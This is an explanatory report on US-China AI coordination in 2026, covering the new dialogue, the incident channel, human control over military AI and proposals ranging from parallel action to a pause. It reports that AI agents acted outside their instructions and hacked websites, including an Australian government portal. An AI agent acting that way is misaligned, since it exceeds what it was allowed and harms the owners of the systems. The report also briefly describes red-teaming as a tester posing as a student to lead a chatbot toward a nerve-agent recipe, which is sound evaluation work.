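# Building AI coordination between the United States and China step by step: from dialogue to common standards

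## What coordination means here, and who would carry it out

Coordination on AI between the United States and China means any arrangement in which the two governments jointly address dangers from advanced AI models while still competing over most other aspects of the technology. It can be as limited as an annual meeting or as extensive as a test that every developer in both countries has to run. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI and to open a line for reporting AI incidents. American officials call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026); Chinese officials call them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

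### Models, tests and talks

The talks concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Such a model can be open-weight or closed. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters (the weights). A hospital, for example, can download one and retrain it on its own records without any further contact with the developer. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and customers use it through a controlled service. In June 2026, the American company Anthropic released a closed model, Claude Fable 5, and withdrew it from the public within days, after the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). A developer cannot recall an open-weight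 model in this way, because the copies are on other people's machines. Chinese developers publish almost all their models openly, which is one reason why the same rule can burden developers in the two countries very differently.

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as those in Fable 5 that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model do harm or fail, to find weaknesses before others do. For example, a tester might pose as a chemistry student and ask a chatbot a series of questions that lead towards the recipe for a nerve agent. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before anyone makes it available, and can include red-teaming. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, for instance, developers can choose to give government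 agencies up to 30 days with a model before release, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I and unofficial talks between experts Track II. American and Chinese officials held a Track I meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of Track II meetings where Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, have signed statements with Western colleagues on red lines for AI.

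### Why one country's measures fall short

Officials and analysts in both countries repeatedly raise the same few dangers. Cyberattack is the most immediate. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and the company decided not to release the model publicly. Another danger is AI's help with biological and chemical weapons, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee lists, along with nuclear misuse, in its official framework of AI risks. A third is that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, sometimes act outside their instructions. The American company OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Criminals, terrorists and other non-state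 actors could misuse AI for both cyberattacks and weapons, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave misuse by such actors as the reason for wanting a protocol with China in May 2026.

Each government can do a lot by regulating the developers on its own soil, but its rules on testing, for example, do not bind laboratories in the other country. A criminal in a third country can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards and, if the model is open-weight, may be able to remove them. Domestic restrictions can also push foreign users towards the other country's models. Asia Society suggests that the June order against Fable 5 may have had this effect, by prompting companies and governments elsewhere to look at Chinese open-weight models, which such an order cannot restrict.

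Accidents raise a separate problem. The agents that got into the Australian portal came from an American company. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says that if similar agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Better domestic regulation might make such accidents rarer, but it would not give the affected government a reason to believe that one was an accident.

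Some American officials favour the simpler remedy of staying ahead. Bessent said in November that American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Whoever has the strongest model can probably find and repair vulnerabilities first, but a lead gives no control over models that people have already downloaded and does not clear up misunderstandings. Bessent evidently sees no conflict between staying ahead and talking, since he runs the talks.

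### Five levels of coordination

It helps to separate five levels by what each demands of a government.

*Talking* requires the least of the two governments. They need only an official with a mandate, an agenda and a date for the next meeting, and neither has to disclose anything it wants to keep private. Because so little is required, they can also talk for years without changing anything.

*Notifying* means warning the other government of a serious AI incident. To do this, a government needs a definition of an incident, an office staffed at all hours, and a way to hear about the incident from the private company where it probably began. It must also be willing to admit an embarrassing failure to a rival. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that the definition is obvious, since it might cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash.

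*Exchanging methods* means showing the other side which tasks one uses to test models, how much effort goes into drawing out their abilities, and what score is a cause for alarm. This requires people who test models themselves and a decision on how much they may reveal. That decision is difficult. Under the June order, for example, American security agencies are to draw up a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, for advanced cyber capabilities. They will keep it secret because the thresholds could reveal what the United States itself can do in cyberspace.

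*Sharing defences* goes further, because one government gives the other something that works, such as a fix for a software flaw or a filter for dangerous questions. Inside the United States, there is a precedent in the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons. It worked with Anthropic on classifiers for nuclear safeguards, and other developers are receiving the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The record between the two countries is less encouraging. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help organisations protect their systems against the attacks that Mythos makes possible. The project had no Chinese organisations among its original members, and by July it had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank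 that asked for access to Mythos.

*Applying common standards* is the most demanding form of coordination. A common standard is a definition, test method, threshold or required practice that both countries apply, whether or not a treaty binds them. A government can promise this only if it can get its own developers to comply, and it will want a way to know whether the other side's developers comply too. The political will is also in doubt. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

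This order is a proposal. It runs roughly from the least to the most demanding step, but governments can take several steps at once or skip some. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent already aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share practices for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. Those aims cover the first three levels. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed on part of a shared norm, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but there was still no sign of a working incident channel. There is also a case for swapping the second and third levels, since comparing test methods does not require either side to admit a failure. MacCarthy and Schonander would not pursue every level. They would have the two sides exchange technical practices without seeking a treaty or shared norms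 for now.

### Who has authority and who has skill

The higher levels of coordination need officials who can both evaluate a model and make commitments for their government. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test frontier models and the people with the power to make decisions are mostly different people. The table lists the main bodies by their expertise and authority. It is based on Asia Society's mid-2026 analysis, updated with changes reported up to November.

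| Body | Authority | Technical skill with frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| Treasury | Leads the AI talks with China | Small staff, little history of AI work |
| State Department | Diplomacy, arms control, technology supply-chain alliances | Little of its own |
| Commerce Department | Export controls on chips and, since June, on some models | Has CAISI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within Commerce | None over releases; tests by voluntary agreement | The largest pool in the government |
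| National Security Agency and National Cyber Director | Cyber operations and cyber policy; a part in the secret evaluations | Strong at the former, on cyber matters |
| NNSA | Nuclear security | Has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024 |
| Super Intelligence Force, at the White House | Coordinates agencies and makes recommendations | None reported |
| **China** | | |
| Vice Premier He Lifeng's economic team | Trade negotiations with the United States, including the AI talks | None reported |
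| Foreign Ministry | Represents China in international AI forums | Relies on outside experts |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Clears generative AI services; oversees algorithms, content and data | Draws on technical bodies such as the national computer emergency team |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Has affiliated research institutes |
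| TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee | Writes standards under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance | Issued China's AI Safety Governance Framework |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | None | Some member institutes test models; the association does not |

The first difficulty on the American side is that Bessent does not oversee the people who test AI models. He has the president's confidence and, as of November, conducts the talks, but CAISI, which has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, belongs to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. The two men disagreed for months over how tightly to restrict China's access to American chips, and Bessent won that argument just before he left for Shenzhen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*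 (2026). Bessent has since played down the dispute, but he will need Lutnick's staff for anything beyond the first level or two.

CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, and Commerce replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official. In June administration officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they implemented the executive order. Meanwhile, the National Cyber Director was seeking to lead on frontier models, and Asia Society expects the National Security Agency to insist on a large role in deciding when developers release them. The State Department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability that would suit some subjects, but the department's most visible recent work on AI has been Pax Silica, an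 initiative to secure supply chains with partner countries. Nine of them signed a declaration with the United States days before the Shenzhen summit (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

Trump added another body on 4 October, when he put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Force is separate from the Super Intelligence Dialogue, though both use the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence" and has told federal agencies to use. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer by training and has no background in technology, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) notes. The Force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and they report to Trump and his chief of staff. The announced names include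 nobody from Treasury, State or Commerce, which respectively handle the talks, diplomacy and testing. The Force may still matter for notification because its charter, according to Cybernews, includes a review of how the government receives reports of breaches, hacks and other incidents. The Force's report is due within 120 days, so around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

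In China, trade negotiators are in charge of the talks. The Commerce Ministry placed the first AI dialogue, held in September, under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, names He Lifeng as the Chinese lead and Bessent as the American one. He Lifeng is the vice premier responsible for finance, commerce and trade with the United States. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology, while the Cyberspace Administration answers to a party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a seat. He Lifeng can therefore take a message to China's top leaders, but he cannot by himself give orders to the regulators or the security services. The Foreign Ministry is weaker still, with neither the rank nor the budget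 to direct them.

The Chinese body closest to CAISI in purpose is probably CnAISDA, but the resemblance is loose because CAISI is a government agency and CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. CnAISDA was unveiled in February 2025, and its members include Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Beijing Academy is on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations under export restrictions, which would make its presence at a government meeting awkward. American officials who want to compare test methods would have to ask their Chinese counterparts to pick an institute, and no one has announced such a choice.

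The 2024 meeting in Geneva shows how much the choice of people can matter, although accounts of it differ. MacCarthy and Schonander write that American technical experts met Chinese political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted towards trade and politics. Asia Society says the channel relied on generalist diplomats and White House security staff, and that it lapsed after the change of administration because no institution with technical skill and authority supported it. Bessent and He are at least well matched in rank, but neither government has said which of its agencies will supply the testers or who will answer the incident line. VOA, citing people interviewed by Reuters, reported that in mid-November the line was not yet working and the two governments still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

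## What the two governments have agreed so far

In November 2023, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety by 28 countries and the European Union. The two governments have published no joint text on AI of their own. Outsiders know what they agreed with each other from readouts, which are each government's own summaries of a meeting, and from remarks by officials, most of them American. A promise in both readouts is stronger than one made by a single official on television, because both governments have publicly accepted it.

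### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through talks between the two governments. China's Foreign Ministry listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results. Both governments said officials would meet, but neither gave an agenda.

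American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration. Unlike Yang, Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy full time, but neither of them tested models for a living. This may explain why MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with Asia Society about how technical the American side was.

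The mismatch also showed in what each side reported afterwards. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. American officials had warned beforehand that they did not expect any concrete result, and the two governments never held a second round. They co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations General Assembly that year, but the resolutions are not binding and required little of either government.

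Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The quotation is from the White House readout, and the Chinese government made the same point in its own. This is still the clearest commitment on AI that the two countries have made to each other, but it covers only the decision to use the weapons. A program may still sort radar data or recommend a response, so the commitment does not address the danger that a faulty program misleads the person who decides.

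The Lima statement repeated existing US policy, since the Pentagon had committed to human involvement in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. In May 2024, a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar declaration, so only Xi's agreement was new. Neither government offered the other a way to verify its commitment, and it isn't obvious how they could, since that would mean showing a rival how one's nuclear command works.

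### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and American and Chinese officials announced different things. Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent thought China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead. The Chinese government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI but gave no date. Soon after the summit, the Washington think tank CSIS reported in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the United States had issued no similar statement.

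The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit begins with a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and an invitation for Xi to come to Washington in the autumn. Chinese commentators were more willing to count AI among the summit's results. A centre at Fudan University (2026) wrote on 25 May that the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. On 24 July, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the two presidents' "important consensus" on AI, according to the Beijing News's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026). Neither government had published the content of that consensus.

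Trump said he had raised cybersecurity with Xi in Beijing and that Xi had talked about American cyberattacks, CSIS reports. Each president therefore already had a grievance of the kind that an incident channel is supposed to handle.

Bessent, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on Sunday, 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade and mentions AI only in its last sentence, without details. 聯合新聞網 reports that the two teams discussed the risks and public benefits of AI, agreed on a dedicated channel for major incidents and planned another round for the last quarter of the year. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. If these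 accounts are right, the negotiators had settled most of what the two presidents announced a few days later.

China's Commerce Ministry called the New York talks the "first dialogue on AI". This leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva, so it makes sense only when counting from the start of the current arrangement under the trade consultations.

Xi then went to Washington on a state visit. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese readout of his talks with Trump, Xi said the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The White House fact sheet, published on 25 September, states that the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", that the next exchange would take place by November, and that there would be a communication channel for incidents. Chinese sources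 give nearly the same account. In a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the business magazine Caixin describes an agreement on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

The two governments' versions match on this point. But the agreement is thin, because neither version defines an incident, specifies who will attend or sets out what either government must do after a warning. American officials also quickly set limits on it. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

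### One dialogue, two names

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The Chinese record does not support this. Caixin uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhineng*, for both the dialogue and the incidents. Reuters reported in September that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, which stops short of adopting it. Trump nevertheless told reporters on 20 November that Xi liked the term too.

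The official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting the day before suggests that Chinese officials deal with the problem by letting each president use his preferred word at home, without either having to correct the other. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), which the Cyberspace Administration republished, uses the Chinese word for super intelligence once, when it paraphrases Trump's proposal for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xi's own remarks, a paragraph earlier, are about artificial intelligence.

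The difference is harmless as long as "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing. VOA, an American government broadcaster, explains that SI is what people commonly call AI. But the same article quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who uses "superintelligence" for a future system "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". If negotiators write a rule for "SI incidents", a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether it covers an attack using an ordinary model that anyone can download today. The negotiators could avoid this argument by defining an incident by the harm it does.

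### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent gave a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. It remains the only official account of what the dialogue might do beyond exchanging views. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command".

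Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, but he said only that he expected them to exchange testing practices. No Chinese official is on record as promising that exchange. In May he had similarly said that the delegations would set up a protocol of best practices, and six months later he still spoke of best practices as a future step. By then their content had shifted from keeping models away from criminals and terrorists to testing models before release, which would require more of developers.

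Bessent may have been describing something the teams had discussed in private. If so, Chinese officials would have had little reason to announce it first, since the American government itself relies on voluntary agreements for pre-release evaluation. Still, until a Chinese official confirms it, this is best read as an American proposal. Bessent acknowledged in the same speech that the two countries' approaches "will not always converge".

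### Four accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Accounts of what they agreed on AI differ, and Trump's own account has changed.

The Chinese account is short. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI security risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The remark comes at the end of a paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs and telecom fraud, and it does not mention the armed forces. Xinhua presents it as Xi's view of what the countries should do. Xinhua does report that both presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", the phrase they had adopted in May.

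Bessent was much more specific on CNBC the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Later in the interview, he described the agreement differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times.

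The two wordings set different rules. "Any military decisions" would include a missile-defence system that fires at an incoming rocket by itself because a person would be too slow. "No major military operation" exempts such systems and requires only that a person be involved in launching a large operation. Even the weaker version is unclear. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander could approve an entire operation once or would have to confirm each strike. If one approval were enough, software could pick hundreds of targets after a single human decision, and both governments could say they had kept the agreement.

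It is also unclear whether Xi agreed to anything about the military. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both Bessent's and Xinhua's wording, and only Bessent's refers to military decisions. The Chinese wording had appeared before, in the headline of Stan's report on the Washington talks in September, which quotes the phrase "always under human control". Xi may have repeated his usual line, and Bessent may have taken it to cover weapons. Or the presidents may have discussed weapons in detail, and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publish a promise about their armed forces. The public record does not show which happened, but in either case the United States has no Chinese text to cite if it wants to hold China to the rule.

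The 2024 Lima statement covers only nuclear weapons, but both governments have put it in writing. The understanding Bessent describes covers far more, including the conventional operations in which armies already use AI to sort drone footage and assess threats, but it rests on his word. At a later meeting, the governments could write down the broader rule with at least one example of a "major" operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

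Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agrees with the principle. He says that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents, and that without defined limits, commanders on any side could come to depend on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. He adds that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Until officials have such scenarios, they will find it hard to say which decisions most need human involvement.

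Trump's remarks on AI varied within two days. At the APEC summit, he called the technology "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. Yet on the same day, Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought some minimal limits would be a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (2026).

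At the end of September, Trump said that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. But at the White House on 20 November he said, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report on an Arizona station's site, treats this as a new move for Trump and notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

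These statements are partly compatible. Trump and Kratsios object above all to international bodies with power over American companies, and Trump stressed that the guardrails would be between "the two of us". A deal between only the two governments would avoid that objection. But "anything to control or stifle" is broader than "globalist", and if Trump means it literally, he has ruled out bilateral limits too. For now, "joint guardrails" is a statement of intent by one president, and his officials will have to find out how broadly he objects to controls before they can offer the Chinese side anything firm.

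### The commitments side by side

The table sets out the main commitments. Words in quotation marks are the officials' own, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Date and place | Commitment | US wording | Chinese wording | Text published? | Known implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Nov 2023, Woodside | Government talks on AI | Talks to address the risks of advanced AI | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Yes, in separate readouts | One meeting, Geneva, May 2024 |
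| 16 Nov 2024, Lima | People decide on nuclear use | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Same in substance | Yes, in separate readouts | None made public |
| 13–15 May 2026, Beijing | A dialogue, or a protocol against misuse | Bessent: a protocol of best practices | A bilateral AI dialogue, undated | Chinese announcement of the dialogue; no protocol | AI talks in New York, 20 Sept |
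| 25 Sept 2026, Washington | Continuing dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue on "risks and benefits" | China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits | Yes, in separate summaries; no terms of reference | Next round reportedly set for 27 Nov |
| 25 Sept 2026, Washington | Incident channel | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents | Yes, in separate summaries; no definition of an incident | Not working in mid-November |
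| 10 Nov 2026, New York | Exchange of testing practices | Bessent: "expect to exchange best practices" | None reported | US speech only | None reported |
| 19 Nov 2026, Shenzhen | Humans in military decisions | Bessent: no "major military operation" without a human | Xi: AI always under human control; no mention of the military | No joint or matching text | None reported |
| 19 Nov 2026, Shenzhen | Limits on AI | Trump: "some joint guardrails" | Xi: more coordination against security risks | No joint or matching text | None reported |

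### Did the November round take place?

The dialogue's first deadline was November, and it is uncertain whether the two governments met it. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). The Commerce Ministry had said two weeks earlier that a first dialogue had already taken place in New York, so the ministries may not have agreed on what counted as the first meeting.

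聯合新聞網 later reported that the two sides had confirmed a round of talks for 27 November. It said the teams were preparing under the trade consultations and had held several exchanges, in person and online, on the agenda, participants and topics. These details come from a single outlet. By the end of November there was no confirmed report that the meeting had taken place, and no announcement that it had been cancelled or postponed. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it did not take place, since Xinhua gave the September talks only one sentence.

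The Shenzhen summit could also count as the exchange due by November, at least for the Americans. Bessent said beforehand that the presidents' meeting would advance the new dialogue, and AI did come up there. The summit would satisfy the wording of the White House fact sheet, which requires only an "exchange". It would be a poor substitute for a working session, however, because by Trump's account the presidents did not get as far as definitions. Caixin's caption of 24 November, five days after Shenzhen, still describes the next round as due that month, which suggests that its editors did not count the summit as that round.

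Trump and Xi have one more meeting planned this year. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News Xi would attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December and meet him there. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, but the two presidents could still publish something bilaterally. Matching sentences on military decisions, like those from Lima, would turn Bessent's account into a public commitment by both governments.

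## Choosing a form of coordination and the first subjects

Trump and Xi have agreed that their officials will talk, but they have not said whether those officials should just exchange information or negotiate agreements. Some analysts want each country to act for its own reasons and tell the other what it is doing, while others want negotiated rules on what developers may build and how fast. The more coordination relies on promises, the more each government has to worry about whether the other will keep them.

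### Parallel action

Under parallel action, each side adopts a measure for its own reasons and tells the other, without making the measure conditional on what the other does. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expects the most important decisions to be domestic ones that each government makes out of self-interest. He would treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

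Sheehan thinks that talks can make models in both countries safer even if each country is going to act anyway. American testers could explain how they check whether a model can design a new pathogen, for example, and Chinese regulators could explain how they register and test models without slowing innovation much. Each government would also learn what the other is doing. Without that information, leaders will probably assume that the other side is neglecting safety to get ahead, and they may then neglect it themselves.

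Sheehan would share a technique if it adds much more to safety than to capability. For example, he would want even an adversary to adopt one that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. In practice, nobody will have such precise numbers, and a method for testing whether a model can do something dangerous may also help a developer build a model that can. If the details are too risky to share, Sheehan would have officials discuss their general approach to testing instead.

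None of this requires trust. Sheehan argues that people who talk for long enough can tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. That is plausible, but a well-informed delegation proves only that someone in the government understands the problem, not that any laboratory has changed its practices. Sheehan acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee action.

MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea and offer the 2024 nuclear statement as a model, since the two governments negotiated only when and where to make it. The example also shows the limits of parallel action, because neither country gave up anything it wanted. A developer that spends a month testing a model before release may fall a month behind a foreign competitor. Each government might therefore want to require a month of testing only if the other does too, and parallel action offers no way to arrange that.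 Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

Other analysts want to avoid binding commitments on principle. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports voluntary norms and crisis channels, but warns against letting finance ministries negotiate formal commitments just because they look good at a summit. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at a Brookings Institution event in October whether arms control suited AI. "The short answer is no", he replied, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and he thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

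### A crisis mechanism with red lines

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, does not expect arms control either, but he is more ambitious. He thinks the dialogue could set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines, or acts both governments treat as unacceptable. These would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. Most of them would restrict how people use models while leaving developers free to build better ones.

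Some Chinese scholars have similar ideas. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, along with protected categories of critical infrastructure, which might include hospitals and dams. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University. According to AI Safety in China's May newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, her colleague Sun Chenghao considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines there.

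MacCarthy and Schonander think that Triolo is asking for too much too soon, and would postpone red lines until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. That seems too cautious for some of the subjects Triolo proposes and right for others. Neither government wants a terrorist to make a pathogen, so a red line against helping one do so should be fairly easy to draw. A red line on model theft is much harder to draw. American officials accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and the two governments would have to settle that dispute before they could agree on what counts as theft.

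The United States and China can set up the crisis mechanism before they agree on the red lines. R Street supports such a mechanism, and MacCarthy and Schonander would accept a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens. Since Trump and Xi have agreed to an incident channel, the remaining disagreement is mostly about the red lines.

### Negotiated limits

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, wants both countries to accept limits on their models eventually. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that an effective agreement is unattainable as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for breaking it. For now he recommends a narrow dialogue on safety, together with a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore overstate his position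 when they criticise him for making limits on models a goal of the present dialogue.

Before the Beijing summit in May, McGuire estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States. He thinks tighter controls could extend this gap to 18 or 24 months. In his view, American models would then alarm Chinese leaders enough that they would value even modest limits on those models, and they would keep to a bargain because the United States could detect and punish a breach. He rejects two alternatives: letting China catch up and hoping for good faith, and waiting for AI's equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of that crisis, after years of talks without results.

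McGuire's plan depends on China becoming more willing to negotiate as it falls further behind. But McGuire himself reports that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. If so, an offer from an even stronger United States might make them more suspicious. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks the best guide is nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from behind. McGuire's plan also needs a wide gap, and the gap may be closing. China Daily reports an October estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 9 percent in May. This suggests the pressure would have to work quickly, though it doesn't refute McGuire's estimate, because benchmark percentages don't translate into months.

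McGuire expects the United States to have the most leverage when it is furthest ahead, but that is also when a president has the least reason to limit American developers.

### A pause or a slower pace

The most ambitious design would have the two countries slow down AI development. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a scenario called Plan A, in which American and Chinese leaders delay the creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, told Semafor that he was not against growth, but that people had to avoid the risks to benefit from it.

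*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a sequence that begins with each country declaring its computing infrastructure. All training of new models then pauses, though companies can keep running their existing models. After a long negotiation, training resumes under joint rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* adds that each side would place auditors in the other's data centres and chip factories, so that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were under inspection, and China could be similarly confident about American chips.

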